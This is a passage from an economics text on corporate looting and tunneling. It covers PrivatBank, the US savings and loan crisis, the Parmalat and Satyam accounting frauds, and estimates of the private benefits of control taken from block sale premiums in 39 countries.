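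A later High Court judgment, *JSC Commercial Bank Privatbank v Igor Valeryevich Kolomoisky & Ors* (2025), set the two men's liability at about $1.91 billion, less the real value of assets the bank had received, which left $1.76 billion. Interest added another $1.19 billion.

The owners objected that the bank had not shown that it borrowed to replace the missing money. Trower considered it enough to show that the bank would probably have lent the money or used it to pay down its own debts. He used the average cost of the bank's dollar borrowing, with a minimum of 3 percent, and compounded the interest monthly. He rejected the bank's request to use the cost of its most expensive borrowing, which would have brought the interest to $1.36 billion. The six companies were together liable for only $275.5 million of the principal, because Trower had held them responsible only for loans that the bank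 paid out less than a month before the related supply contract.

The judgment covers about a third of the loss that Kroll estimated, and it does not guarantee that the bank will collect the money. A freezing order had covered the two men's assets since 2017, according to Ukrinform's *UK court orders Kolomoisky, Bogolyubov to pay PrivatBank over $3B*. ZN.UA reports that a Delaware court hearing a similar claim decided in June 2025 that it must respect Ukrainian rulings, one of which had gone against the bank. By early 2018 the state had put $5.4 billion of taxpayers' money into PrivatBank, according to the Kyiv Post.

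## American savings and loans: bankrupting a firm for profit

PrivatBank's owners left Ukrainian taxpayers with the loss because a company's shareholders are not responsible for its debts. If a company fails owing 100 more than its assets are worth, the shareholders lose their shares and the creditors lose the 100. This rule, limited liability, lets people invest in a business without risking their homes. It also protects a controlling shareholder from most of the loss when he drains a company with large debts.

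Suppose a company has assets of 100 and debts of 98, so its equity, the part left for shareholders, is worth 2. Its controller owns 60 percent of the shares and diverts 5 to himself. The first 2 come out of the equity, so he loses 1.20 on his own shares and the minority shareholders lose 0.80. The creditors lose the other 3, which costs him nothing.

Lenders usually guard against this by demanding collateral, restricting dividends or refusing to lend. But insured depositors, like those in Mexico, have little reason to do so. In 1980 the United States raised its deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. The insurance also covered savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and traditionally lent them to home buyers.

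### When owners gain from failure

The economists Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, worked out when the owners of a solvent firm would choose to bankrupt it. Call the true value of the equity V, and the most that the owners can pay themselves now M. If they own all the shares and pay themselves an amount D, what they still own is worth V − D, or nothing if D is larger than V. In total they receive

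D + max(0, V − D)

If the payment D is no more than V, this total equals V, so the owners gain nothing by taking money early. If D is more than V, the total equals D. When M is less than V, the owners can do no better than run the firm well. When M is greater than V, they pay themselves M, borrowing the money if necessary, and let the firm default. Akerlof and Romer call this looting.

Owners who have decided to loot want investments that raise M, even if these are sure to lose money.

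A hypothetical thrift has true equity of 2. It raises 100 in new deposits and lends the money to developers, whose projects will be worth only 70. It also adds 10 in fees and interest to the developers' debts and records this as profit. If the rules require equity of 3 percent of deposits, about 6 here, the thrift can pay its owners 5 and still comply. The example ignores the interest the thrift owes depositors.

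| | At the start | After the loans | After the owners take 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets in the accounts | 100 | 210 | 210 |
| Deposits | 98 | 198 | 203 |
| Equity in the accounts | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| True value of the assets | 100 | 170 | 170 |
| True equity | 2 | –28 | –33 |

The owners get 5 for equity worth 2, a gain of 3. The insurer loses 33, eleven times as much. The other 30 of the insurer's loss is the gap between what the thrift lent and what the projects are worth. Some of it may be fees that the developers kept, and the rest is a deadweight loss.

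Owners may also take money illegally. In a fuller version of the model, they loot if what they can take, minus the expected cost of lawsuits and prosecution, exceeds V. Akerlof and Romer think that most looting of thrifts was illegal. William Black, a former deputy director of a national commission on the crisis, explained why in the discussion of their paper. Large dividends and salaries attracted regulators' attention and could yield only a limited amount. Owners could also take more if the thrift stayed open longer, so they made further illegal loans to keep old ones from defaulting.

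A sale between related companies was harder to challenge. In 1988 Southmark transferred a group of companies to San Jacinto Savings, its wholly owned subsidiary in Houston, in exchange for real estate. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the exchange. By 1990 it was clear that the companies had negative value. This was asset tunneling "in", but San Jacinto had no minority shareholders, so the loss fell on whoever had to repay its depositors.

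### Looting and gambling

Most economists had explained the thrifts' losses as "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a thrift has assets of 98 and deposits of 100, so its shares are worthless. It bets 10 on a project that is equally likely to return 18 or nothing. The bet loses 1 on average, but the equity is worth 6 if it succeeds, and the owners lose nothing more if it fails. The insurer's expected loss rises from 2 to 6.

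A gambler wants the thrift to survive, as did the Mexican bankers whose firms repaid in good years. He has some reason to check his borrowers and control his costs, because every bad loan reduces his winnings if the bet succeeds. A looter has little reason to do either, because he does best when the thrift fails. Akerlof and Romer argue that this explains why many thrifts kept poor loan records, did not verify what borrowers told them, and sometimes did not require an application.

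Gregory Mankiw, one of two economists who commented on the paper, was not convinced that looting was the main motive. He pointed out that an owner who is gambling should also take out as much money as he can, in case the gamble fails. He also thought that gambling for resurrection was unlikely to attract good bankers, which would explain some of the sloppiness.

### How the rules raised M

The crisis began when interest rates rose and thrifts, which had made long mortgages at fixed rates, had to pay depositors more. The FDIC, which insured commercial banks, reports in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* that the industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent. The national commission later estimated that closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurer had only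 $6.3 billion.

The government loosened the rules instead, hoping that thrifts would recover when rates fell. Several of the changes also made looting easier:

- **Capital.** Regulators cut the equity that thrifts needed from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent, and gave new thrifts 20 years to reach it. A new thrift with $2 million of its owners' money could have $1.3 billion in assets within a year.
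- **Ownership.** A thrift had needed at least 400 shareholders, none with more than 10 percent. From April 1982 one person could own all of it, and could pay for it with land.
- **Deposits.** Congress ended the limits on deposit interest rates, so a thrift could raise as much as it wanted by paying slightly more than its competitors.
- **Loans.** Congress also let thrifts lend developers the full appraised value of a project.

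Accounting rules for mergers directly inflated reported profits. Akerlof and Romer give the example of a failed thrift that owes depositors $3.8 billion and holds mortgages with a face value of $4 billion, now worth only $3 billion. Another thrift takes it over for nothing and records the missing $800 million as goodwill. It can write off the goodwill over 40 years, which lowers its reported profit by $20 million a year. It also records the $1 billion difference between the mortgages' face and market values as income over about seven years, or $143 million a year. At 10 percent interest, the takeover actually costs the thrift $80 million a year, but its reported profit rises by $43 million a year, which it can pay out as dividends.

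The industry's goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, two-thirds of the equity that regulators counted. Healthy thrifts might also have accepted such mergers, as regulators urged them to, so this figure does not measure looting.

### Land and construction loans in Texas

Loans to buy land and build on it were well suited to producing paper profits. The FDIC describes a developer who asks for $1 million for two years. The thrift adds a 4 percent fee and 12 percent annual interest to the loan, bringing it to $1.28 million, and pays itself both out of the loan. The loan therefore cannot go into default for two years, even if the project is worthless. Developers often risked none of their own money and could walk away with their fees.

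Loan fees made up nearly all the net income of the fastest-growing thrifts in 1983 and 1984. A thrift that relied on these fees had to keep growing, because new loans covered the losses on old ones. Empire Savings and Loan, in a suburb of Dallas, grew from $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983 and failed in March 1984. Akerlof and Romer describe how its owners and a group of developers sold land back and forth at rising prices, which a friendly appraiser used to justify larger loans. Because regulations limited lending to any one borrower, Empire paid finder's fees to people who brought in new "developers".

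From 1982 to 1986, the assets of Texas thrifts grew by 99 percent and those of Texas banks by 27 percent. Office construction in Dallas continued long after tenants had stopped filling the buildings, as a comparison with Houston shows.

| | Dallas/Fort Worth: new offices, million sq ft | Vacant | Houston: new offices, million sq ft | Vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 14.9 | 20% | 29.2 | 20% |
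| 1984 | 10.8 | 19% | 10.9 | 24% |
| 1985 (estimates) | 20.0 | 23% | 3.5 | 24% |
| 1986 | 14.1 | 32% | 4.3 | 32% |

Houston depended more on oil than Dallas did, so its boom ended sooner. Akerlof and Romer argue that this difference does not explain why lenders paid for so many new offices in Dallas when a fifth of the existing ones were empty. Some of the completed projects in Texas were so poor that their new owners bulldozed them.

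Akerlof and Romer also suggest that a few looters can mislead a whole market. In their model, some developers know the true demand for land and others infer it from the price. When people who borrow from the looters buy land, the price rises, and the uninformed developers mistake this for higher demand and buy more. If only 10 percent of the honest developers know the true demand, the looters raise the price ten times as much as they would if everyone knew it. Robert Hall, the paper's other commentator, thought this required developers to be incredibly naive. The trade press had been reporting fears of overbuilding in Dallas since 1982.

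### How much of the loss was looting?

Akerlof and Romer list about 100 thrifts where investigators suspected fraud. Repaying their depositors cost the government about $54 billion. That figure is the full cost of the failures, so it may include older losses from high interest rates as well as losses from fraud. It leaves out some notorious cases, including Empire, because the authorities had prosecuted them before the lists came out.

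They then estimate what the crisis would have cost without the owners' new incentives. Many thrifts were mutuals, which belonged to their depositors, so no owner could easily take the profits. Between 1983 and 1988, 8.1 percent of mutual thrifts failed, compared with 26.8 percent of those with shareholders. If every thrift had cost as much per dollar of assets as the mutuals did, the total would have been just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars, instead of the actual $140 billion.

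A comparison with savings banks gives a similar answer. They held much the same mortgages as thrifts, but the FDIC restricted their activities and waited for interest rates to fall. Rescuing them cost about $7 billion, equivalent to $28 billion for an industry the size of the thrifts. This is close to the commission's estimate that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost $25 billion, a sum that interest would have roughly doubled by 1993.

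High interest rates can therefore account for perhaps $50 billion to $60 billion of the $140 billion. The remaining $80 billion or so came from what thrifts did afterward, but the comparisons do not show how much was due to looting, gambling or incompetence. Thrifts with shareholders had more reason both to gamble and to loot, and their assets grew more than fourfold while those of the mutuals barely changed. If more of the stock thrifts were in states such as Texas, falling property prices would also explain part of the gap. Hall accepted that the difference in failure rates pointed toward looting, but he thought the savings banks showed only that tighter regulation reduces losses of every kind.

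Interest rates do not distinguish gambling from looting either. The Texas thrifts that later failed charged borrowers interest rates 0.76 percentage points higher than the survivors did, and weak thrifts paid higher rates on insured deposits. The FDIC links the deposit rates to gambling, but looting also requires new deposits and borrowers who will promise high interest.

Hall mainly objected that the paper showed thrifts exaggerating their profits but seldom showed owners receiving the money, and its account of Empire did not mention what the owners got. Congress's audit office, the GAO (1989), had reviewed 26 failed thrifts that accounted for more than half of the insurer's estimated losses over the period it studied. It found serious weaknesses in internal controls at virtually all of them, which carelessness could also explain. According to *More Than a Whiff of Fraud*, a Los Angeles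 Times opinion article on the review, the GAO also found conflicts of interest among officers and directors at 20 of the 26 and excessive pay and benefits at 17. These findings support the claim that insiders profited, but they do not establish how much insiders took or whether they meant the thrifts to fail.

Mankiw argued that bad luck could make a gamble look like looting. He said that if oil prices had doubled in 1986 instead of halving, people would have treated the owners of Texas thrifts as heroes. He may be right about many of them, but Empire failed two years before oil prices collapsed, and offices in Dallas were already empty in 1983.

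The FDIC concludes that the crisis was mainly a failure of public policy and that most thrifts did not have widespread fraud. Akerlof and Romer can accept much of this, since they also blame regulators for letting M exceed V. A small number of looted thrifts could also have caused a large share of the losses. Economists had still not settled the causes when Steinreich (2014) published *The Savings and Loan Debacle Twenty-Five Years Later*.

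### Who paid

The FDIC puts the final cost of the crisis at about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Healthy thrifts and commercial banks paid roughly another $30 billion in charges, according to Econlib. Calavita, Pontell and Tillman, in *Fraud and Politics in the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the cost to taxpayers at $500 billion, several times what government auditors found.

Honest competitors also paid more for deposits. In Texas, insolvent thrifts were competing for the same depositors, so even sound banks and thrifts had to offer an estimated half a percentage point or more above the usual rate.

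*Bank and Thrift Criminal Fraud* counts 2,603 convictions for fraud at banks and thrifts, with 1,700 people sentenced to prison. Courts ordered the defendants to pay more than $846 million, but the government collected only about $38 million, or 4.5 percent. An owner deciding whether to loot would have had more reason to fear prison than having to pay.

When a looted thrift had minority shareholders, they could lose no more than their shares were worth. In the example with equity of 2 and a controller who owned 60 percent, their loss was at most 0.80, compared with the insurer's loss of 33.

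## Parmalat and Satyam: diversion hidden by false accounts

The thrifts' paper profits came from real loans, though these were worth far less than the accounts claimed. Managers at Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, and Satyam, an Indian software company, recorded bank deposits that did not exist. Ratio tests like those for Coca-Cola's bottler fail in such cases because the ratios use the invented numbers.

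A false bank balance can hide a theft or support invented profits. If a controller takes 30 from a company with 100 in the bank, its accountants can keep recording 100. A company with 70 in the bank can also record 100 by falsely claiming to have earned another 30. The accounts look the same in both cases, so a false balance does not by itself show that anyone took money.

### Parmalat and the Tanzi family's businesses

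Calisto Tanzi turned Parmalat into a multinational with 36,000 employees. According to *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005), his family controlled it through a private company that held about 51 percent of the listed parent. The family also owned businesses that lost money. Tanzi had guaranteed the debts of Odeon TV, a television channel that he sold in 1989 and later went bankrupt. Parmalat's finance chief, Fausto Tonna, told prosecutors that Parmalat had provided the money to pay those debts. The family's travel company, which Tanzi's daughter ran, reached sales of about €550 million but built up heavy losses. Parmalat itself bought the football club Parma Calcio, and Tanzi's son Stefano became its president.

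The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Parmalat because it had sold more than $1 billion of debt to American investors. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Parmalat sent about €350 million to businesses of Tanzi family members between 1997 and 2003 and got no equivalent services in return. The payments were at most €31 million a year before 2001, then rose to €88 million in 2001 and €161 million in 2002, the last full year before the collapse. Lending to the owners of failing Mexican banks also surged shortly before those banks collapsed.

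Parmalat recorded these payments as money that the family businesses owed it. It then used transfers and forgeries to make the debts look like those of unrelated customers. The businesses could not repay, so Parmalat should have recorded the payments as losses. In 2002, that would have removed about half of the roughly €300 million in pre-tax profit that its main operating company reported.

The family may also have taken money before it reached Parmalat. The administrator who ran the company after its collapse alleged that Tetra Pak, which supplied its cartons, paid discounts into the account of a company the family owned. These averaged about $15 million a year from 1995 to 2003. Parmalat would simply have appeared to pay more for its cartons.

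### Borrowing against invented cash

Parmalat's own business earned far too little to support its debts. Ferrarini and Giudici cite the administrator's finding that the group used €14.2 billion between 1990 and its collapse, of which banks supplied €13.2 billion and operations only €1.1 billion. Interest and fees took €5.3 billion, so the group had to keep borrowing to service its debt.

Parmalat hid the diversion by reporting cash that did not exist. At the end of 2002 it reported €5.4 billion of debt and €3.36 billion of cash and securities. A lender relying on those figures would have seen a large company with net debt of only about €2 billion.

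Most of the false assets were in Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary. When a customer failed to pay an operating company, Parmalat could move the bad debt to Bonlat, which kept recording it at full value. Tonna admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented. They included €3.95 billion supposedly held in an account at Bank of America, for which Parmalat had forged a confirmation letter.

| | Reported | Actual |
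|---|---|---|
| Bonlat's Bank of America account, end of 2002 | €3.95 billion | 0 |
| Parmalat's debt, September 2003 | €6.4 billion | at least €14.3 billion |
| Parmalat's net worth, September 2003 | €2.1 billion | about –€11.2 billion |

Parmalat's combination of large debts and large cash balances was suspicious. On 5 December 2002 an analyst at Merrill Lynch asked why the company kept borrowing when its cash pile was growing, and advised investors to sell. The analyst estimated that Parmalat was paying 0.9 percentage points more on its debt than it earned on its cash, which on €3.3 billion would waste about €30 million a year. Other analysts accepted that Parmalat was saving for acquisitions or holding cash abroad for tax reasons.

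Parmalat's share price fell 45 percent between November 2002 and February 2003, and the company cancelled a bond issue. It complained to Consob, the Italian market regulator, about share price manipulation, and mentioned that Lehman Brothers and other banks were privately telling clients that Parmalat's reports were false. Consob then began to investigate.

In November 2003 Parmalat's main auditor, Deloitte, refused to approve its half-year accounts, partly because it could not verify about €500 million in a Cayman fund called Epicurum. According to Time's *How It All Went So Sour*, Parmalat had invented the fund to take over some of Bonlat's fictitious assets. In early December Parmalat failed to repay a €150 million bond on time. On 9 December Stefano Tanzi told a New York private equity firm that the reported cash did not exist. On 17 December, according to CFO's *Will Parmalat become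 the Enron of Europe?*, Bank of America denied having the account. Parmalat filed for bankruptcy a week later.

### Convictions and claims at Parmalat

A court in Parma sentenced Tanzi to 18 years in prison. According to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, an appeal court reduced this to 17 years and 10 months, and in March 2014 Italy's highest court cut another five months and upheld 15 convictions over the collapse, in which 38,000 savers were defrauded. Tanzi had also received a final sentence of 8 years and 1 month for market rigging. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented investors, says that he served just over two years before moving to house arrest.

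The main convictions were for fraudulent bankruptcy. Lawyers disagree about whether that crime requires proof that the defendant's acts caused the company to fail, a dispute examined in *Sentenze Parmalat vs Corvetta* (Balato, 2015). The convictions therefore don't establish how much of the shortfall the family's withdrawals caused.

More than 7,000 investors joined the Milan criminal trial as claimants because Italy had no class action. The administrator and a group of asset managers instead sued auditors and banks in the United States, where plaintiffs can force defendants to hand over more documents. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed three lawsuits against Bank of America and the auditing firm Grant Thornton, according to Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*. Parmalat settled with the SEC in July 2004, accepting a court order and promising to reform how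 it was run.

### Satyam's invented customers

Satyam had more than 50,000 employees and many real customers, but on 7 January 2009 its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed in a letter that the company had invented more than $1 billion of cash and bank balances. Its actual balances were $66 million. The SEC's *Complaint* (2011) against Satyam quotes his description of the fraud as "like riding a tiger, not knowing how to get off without being eaten".

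Between 2003 and September 2008, Satyam employees acting on senior managers' orders created 6,603 false invoices, some for customers that did not exist. These added $1.12 billion to revenue, about 15 percent of the reported total. A special login hid the invoices from business unit heads, who would have known that their staff had never done the work. Managers then forged bank statements to show that the customers had paid.

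| September 2008 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Account at Bank of Baroda | $379.6 million | $10.8 million |
| Fixed deposits at other banks, with interest | $784.6 million | $2.1 million |

By late 2008 Raju's family and its associates owned only about 8.6 percent of Satyam, according to Varottil (2015). Under the 20 percent rule that La Porta and colleagues used, Satyam would have had no controlling owner, but Raju was its chairman and his brother Rama was its chief executive. Raju wrote that he had kept reported profits high because poor results would have invited a takeover, which would have exposed the fraud. A family with a majority of the votes would not have had to fear a takeover.

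### The attempt to buy the Maytas companies

On 16 December 2008 Satyam announced that it would buy control of Maytas Properties and Maytas Infra, property and construction companies that Raju and his brother controlled. Investors objected that most of Satyam's liquid assets would go to the Raju family in return for unrelated businesses during a recession. The purchase would have been a clear example of asset tunneling "in".

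Raju's letter gives a different motive, describing the purchase as a last attempt to replace Satyam's fictitious assets with real ones. Suppose the accounts show 1,000 in the bank, and Satyam agrees to buy the family's companies for 1,000 when they are worth only 600.

| | If Satyam's cash is real | If Satyam's cash is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Satyam pays | 1,000 | 0 |
| Satyam receives companies worth | 600 | 600 |
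| Satyam's real gain or loss | –400 | +600 |
| Cash in the accounts afterward | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the family would hand over real property and never collect the price. Satyam's accounts would replace a false deposit of 1,000 with companies recorded at 1,000. If an auditor later found that the companies were worth 600, Satyam could blame the gap on falling property prices. The family would lose property worth 600, less its small share of Satyam's gain, but would no longer have to fear that someone would check the bank balance.

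The plan may not have been so harmless to other shareholders, since the explanation comes from Raju himself, after the purchase had failed. Satyam could also have used its false accounts to borrow real money and pay the family with it. The other shareholders would then have borne the cost of both the overpayment and the debt.

Investors stopped the purchase within a day by selling their shares and questioning the managers. Satyam's New York shares fell from the previous day's close of $12.55 to $5.70. Satyam cancelled the purchase that evening, and the shares recovered to $8.55 the next day. Investors had recognized the self-dealing without knowing that the reported cash was false. Raju confessed three weeks later, and when trading resumed, the shares closed at $1.46.

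### Who gained from Satyam's share price

The family's clearest gains came from the inflated share price. From August 2007 to November 2008, the family's companies borrowed 12.6 billion rupees from financial institutions against Satyam shares pledged by SRSR, a holding company that owned most of the family's shares.

Borrowing in this way can be much like selling the shares at an inflated price. Suppose the family borrows 100 against shares with a market price of 180 that are really worth 40. If the fraud comes out, the lender can sell the shares for only about 40. The family keeps the other 60 or so at the lender's expense, unless the lender can recover it from the borrower's other assets. If the lender sells the shares before the news breaks, the buyers bear the loss instead.

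India's securities regulator, SEBI, has been trying to recover the gains since 2014. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Order in the matter of Satyam Computers Services Limited* (2023) describes SEBI's first order, which told the two brothers to repay 5.4 billion rupees from share sales and the 12.6 billion in loans. A second order attributed gains to SRSR and to relatives instead. A tribunal found the orders contradictory and sent them back. In 2018 the Supreme Court cleared everyone who had appealed against the second order except SRSR and a third brother, Suryanarayana. It agreed with the tribunal that SRSR was a front through which Ramalinga and Rama Raju had sold their shares.

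The tribunal later told SEBI to subtract the shares' true value from the sale proceeds. SEBI proposed a true value of 23.25 percent of the market price, based on the 58 rupees a share that Tech Mahindra, Satyam's new owner, had offered in 2009. This made about 77 percent of the proceeds an unlawful gain. The brothers replied that 58 rupees was a fire-sale price. They also argued that the fraud was still small when they sold shares in 2005, so only 4.63 percent of the proceeds was unlawful. They said they had spent the proceeds on an ambulance service and a charitable foundation.

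On 30 November 2023 SEBI ordered the three brothers, SRSR and two former finance executives to repay 6.24 billion rupees plus 12 percent annual interest from January 2009, according to The Tribune. With simple interest, the total would nearly triple by the end of 2023. SEBI also barred Ramalinga and Rama Raju from the securities market until July 2028. The order could take effect only when the Supreme Court allowed it, and the two brothers' appeals were still pending there.

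American investors had other remedies. The SEC says institutional holders of Satyam's New York shares lost more than $450 million. A US class action ended in a settlement in September 2011, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Satyam paid the SEC a $10 million penalty, and Satyam's auditors paid $6 million, according to the Associated Press (2011).

### Why the people checking the accounts missed it

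A bank balance is one of the easiest items in a company's accounts to check, because an auditor can ask the bank directly. But Grant Thornton, which audited Parmalat's subsidiary Bonlat, certified its accounts based on a forged reply. Italian law required companies to change auditors every nine years. Ferrarini and Giudici report the allegation that two Grant Thornton partners feared Deloitte would discover the fraud when it took over the Parmalat audit, and suggested moving the fictitious assets to Bonlat, which Grant Thornton could go on auditing. Italy's highest court later confirmed the guilt of one of the partners, Maurizio Bianchi, according to Blitz Quotidiano.

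The rotation rule still helped, since the new main auditor, Deloitte, eventually refused to approve the accounts. But this took years, because changing the main auditor did not change the auditor of the subsidiary that held the false assets.

The SEC (2011) found that Satyam's auditors, five Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers, had repeatedly conducted deficient audits. Satyam's former head of internal audit was a defendant in the Indian criminal trial, so the board could not rely on its own staff to catch what the outside auditors missed. Parmalat's board lacked independent directors, as *Corporate Governance Failures* notes, and its founder was both chairman and chief executive.

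Parmalat's lenders had a commercial reason not to ask hard questions, because the group's constant borrowing earned them fees. The administrator alleged that Citigroup knew Parmalat was counting some customer debts twice to raise money. Public supervisors also had an incomplete view. The Bank of Italy kept a register of bank loans, but foreign banks had supplied about 80 percent of Parmalat's bank finance, and the Bank of Italy's governor said this limited what the register could show.

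In both cases, investors and analysts suspected trouble before regulators did. They had less information than the auditors, but they could act on a suspicion by selling. They became suspicious because the companies acted in ways that made no sense if the accounts were true, such as borrowing at high rates while reporting billions in cash.

### Tunneling or ordinary earnings fraud?

At Parmalat the family clearly took money from the company, but most of the shortfall seems to have had other causes. The €350 million that the SEC identified is about 2.5 percent of the €14.2 billion the group used. The administrator also found €2.3 billion in unexplained transactions. Even if the family received all of that as well, its total would be less than a fifth of the €14.2 billion.

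These figures understate the cost of diversion because Parmalat had to borrow to replace what the family took, and that debt grew with interest, as the rolled-over loans at PrivatBank did. Some of the €5.3 billion in interest and fees should therefore be counted in that cost. Italy's finance police also concluded that a large part of the group's bank loans had gone to tourism, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Parmalat was both a case of tunneling and a failing business that hid its losses, and the false accounts allowed both to continue.

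The case for tunneling is weaker at Satyam. One group of investors accused the founders of pillaging the company for eight years, according to Courthouse News, but SEBI pursued gains from trading and pledging shares, and the SEC's complaint describes invented income. Satyam's false bank balances offer a rough test. If insiders had been secretly draining real cash, the false balances should have grown faster than the false revenue, because they would have had to cover both that revenue and the missing cash. Instead they grew more slowly. From March 2004 to September 2008 they rose by about $840 million, while Satyam recorded about $1.1 billion of false revenue. The difference could have remained in the accounts as unpaid customer bills.

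The share dealings of the Satyam chairman's family took value from outsiders, as equity tunneling does. But the money came from lenders and people buying shares, and Satyam itself lost nothing when the family sold or pledged its stake.

The test cannot rule out earlier theft. Satyam already had about $308 million in false balances in March 2004, but the SEC counted only $46 million of false revenue for the year ending that month. SEBI dates the falsification to January 2001, so the difference may be profits managers invented before the period the SEC examined, or real money someone had already taken.

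## Sales of control in 39 countries: estimating private benefits from the price of a block

The accounts of Parmalat and Satyam were false, so investors could not learn from them what insiders were taking. The price of control gives another way to estimate it, because a buyer decides what to pay based on what he expects control to be worth to him, including anything he expects to divert.

### Why a controlling block costs extra

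A person who buys a few shares on the stock exchange pays for the dividends, while the buyer of a controlling block, a large holding sold as one lot, also pays for the private benefits of control. The difference in price per share, called the control premium, therefore shows how much the block's buyer thinks those benefits are worth. The economists Michael Barclay and Clifford Holderness introduced this method in 1989. They found that the buyers of 63 large blocks of American shares between 1978 and 1982 paid an average of 16 percent more per share than the market price.

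Barclay and Holderness compared the price of the block with the market price just after the sale was announced, when investors had already allowed for how the new controller might run the firm. Suppose the shares rise from 10 to 12 because investors expect the buyer to cut costs. Every shareholder gains those 2, so a buyer who paid 12 a share for the block paid nothing for private benefits.

Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, applied the method to 39 countries. Their article, which Claessens and Laeven (2006) reprint in *A Reader in International Corporate Finance*, expresses private benefits as a fraction of the firm's equity:

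private benefits = fraction of the shares in the block × (price paid per share − market price) / market price

Suppose a firm has 100 shares. A buyer pays 15 each for 40 of them, and the market price after the announcement is 12. He has paid 120 more than the market value of his shares, and all the firm's shares together are worth 1,200, so private benefits are estimated at 10 percent of the value of the firm's equity. The premium per share is 25 percent, but that figure depends on the size of the block. If he had paid the same extra 120 for 20 shares, the premium would have been 50 percent, although control was worth no more to him.

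Estimated private benefits were higher in a typical Israeli sale. In January 1999 an investment company owned by Sami and Yuli Ofer bought 53 percent of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family for 508 shekels a share. The market price afterward was 363 shekels, which implies private benefits worth 21 percent of the equity.

### Which sales qualify

Dyck and Zingales searched a commercial database of mergers for sales of at least 10 percent of a listed company between 1990 and 2000. The buyer had to go from less than 20 percent of the shares to more than 20 percent and become the largest shareholder. They read news reports on each sale to check that control had changed hands. They normally compared the price of the block with the market price two days after the announcement.

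They dropped sales between related parties, because the price of such a sale need not reflect the value of control. In September 2000, for example, the Thai telecoms tycoon and politician Thaksin Shinawatra and his wife sold 35.4 percent of Shin Corporation to their son and other relatives for 10 baht a share, when the market price was 177 baht. The formula would have put the private benefits at about minus 33 percent of the equity.

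Dyck and Zingales also dropped sales in which the law tied the price of the block to what other shareholders received. In Britain, a buyer who reaches 30 percent must offer the remaining shareholders the same terms, so the seller no longer gets the premium to himself. They therefore kept only British blocks below 30 percent. More than a quarter of these were between 29 and 30 percent, presumably because buyers wanted to avoid the rule. The British figure leaves out sales of majority stakes. Across the whole sample, the premium for a majority stake was higher than the premium for a smaller block by about 9.5 percent of the value of the firm's equity.

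These conditions left 393 sales. The 2002 working paper version of the study, by Dyck and Zingales, had 412 sales and the same average.

### Who gets the gain from a sale

The formula is exact only if the seller receives the full value of control to the buyer. A seller with few competing buyers may have to accept less. Dyck and Zingales credit this point to Nicodano and Sembenelli (2004), who criticize using the average block premium to measure private benefits.

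Suppose the firm's shares are worth 10 each under the old controller and 12 under the new one, and either controller can get private benefits worth 120. The seller's 40 shares and the private benefits are together worth 520 to him, or 13 a share, and 600 to the buyer, or 15 a share. Any price between 13 and 15 a share benefits both.

| | Seller gets all the gain | Seller gets two-thirds | Buyer gets all the gain |
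|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share of the block | 15 | 14.33 | 13 |
| Market price afterward | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Estimated private benefits | 10% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| True private benefits | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The buyer's improvements to the firm cause the error. They raise the market price in full, but they raise the price of the block only as far as the seller can bargain for a share of them. If λ is the seller's share of the gain, the correction is to add

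(1 − λ) × fraction of the shares in the block × rise in the firm's market value / market value afterward

In the middle column this comes to 1/3 × 0.4 × 200/1,200, or 2.2 percent, which brings the estimate back to 10.

Dyck and Zingales used the sales to estimate λ, the seller's share of the gain. The premium was lower when the firm's shares rose more. It would not have depended on the rise if sellers had got the whole gain, and the size of the effect implies that they got about two-thirds. This figure is rough, with a margin of error from about a quarter of the gain to all of it. But correcting for the seller's share usually changes the estimate of private benefits little, because the shares rose by an average of only 6 percent after allowing for market movements. The correction raises the American estimate from 1.0 to 2.7 percent and barely changes the ranking of countries.

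Dyck and Zingales used the same λ, the seller's share of the gain from the sale, for every country. When they let it vary among four groups of countries, sellers seemed to get the smallest share in the countries with the highest premiums. Using a single λ therefore probably understates the differences in private benefits between countries.

### What buyers paid

Estimated private benefits of control averaged 14 percent of the equity if every country counts equally, and 10 percent if every sale does. The table gives the uncorrected estimates for some of the countries.

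| | Sales | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11 | 65% | 49% |
| Czech Republic | 6 | 58% | 35% |
| Austria | 2 | 38% | 38% |
| Italy | 8 | 37% | 16% |
| Turkey | 5 | 37% | 11% |
| Mexico | 5 | 34% | 47% |
| Poland | 4 | 13% | 12% |
| Germany | 17 | 10% | 11% |
| Malaysia | 40 | 7% | 5% |
| United States | 46 | 1% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 41 | 1% | 0% |
| Japan | 21 | –4% | –1% |

Argentina, Colombia, Israel and Venezuela all averaged 27 percent. In 14 countries, including France, Canada and Australia, the average was 3 percent or less.

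The Brazilian figure of 65 percent compares private benefits with the market value of the firm's shares, which already reflects what investors expect the controller to take. If the shares have a market value of 100 and his private benefits are worth 65, the firm is worth 165 in all, and the private benefits are about 39 percent of it, not 65 percent.

Control can also have a negative value. A controller has a large part of his wealth in one company, and he may lose his reputation or face lawsuits if it fails. Most of the Japanese sales involved a company in financial trouble that issued new shares to its rescuer, who had little reason to pay extra. The Japanese result therefore reflects the country's economic problems in the 1990s as well as its rules.

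### Does the premium measure private benefits?

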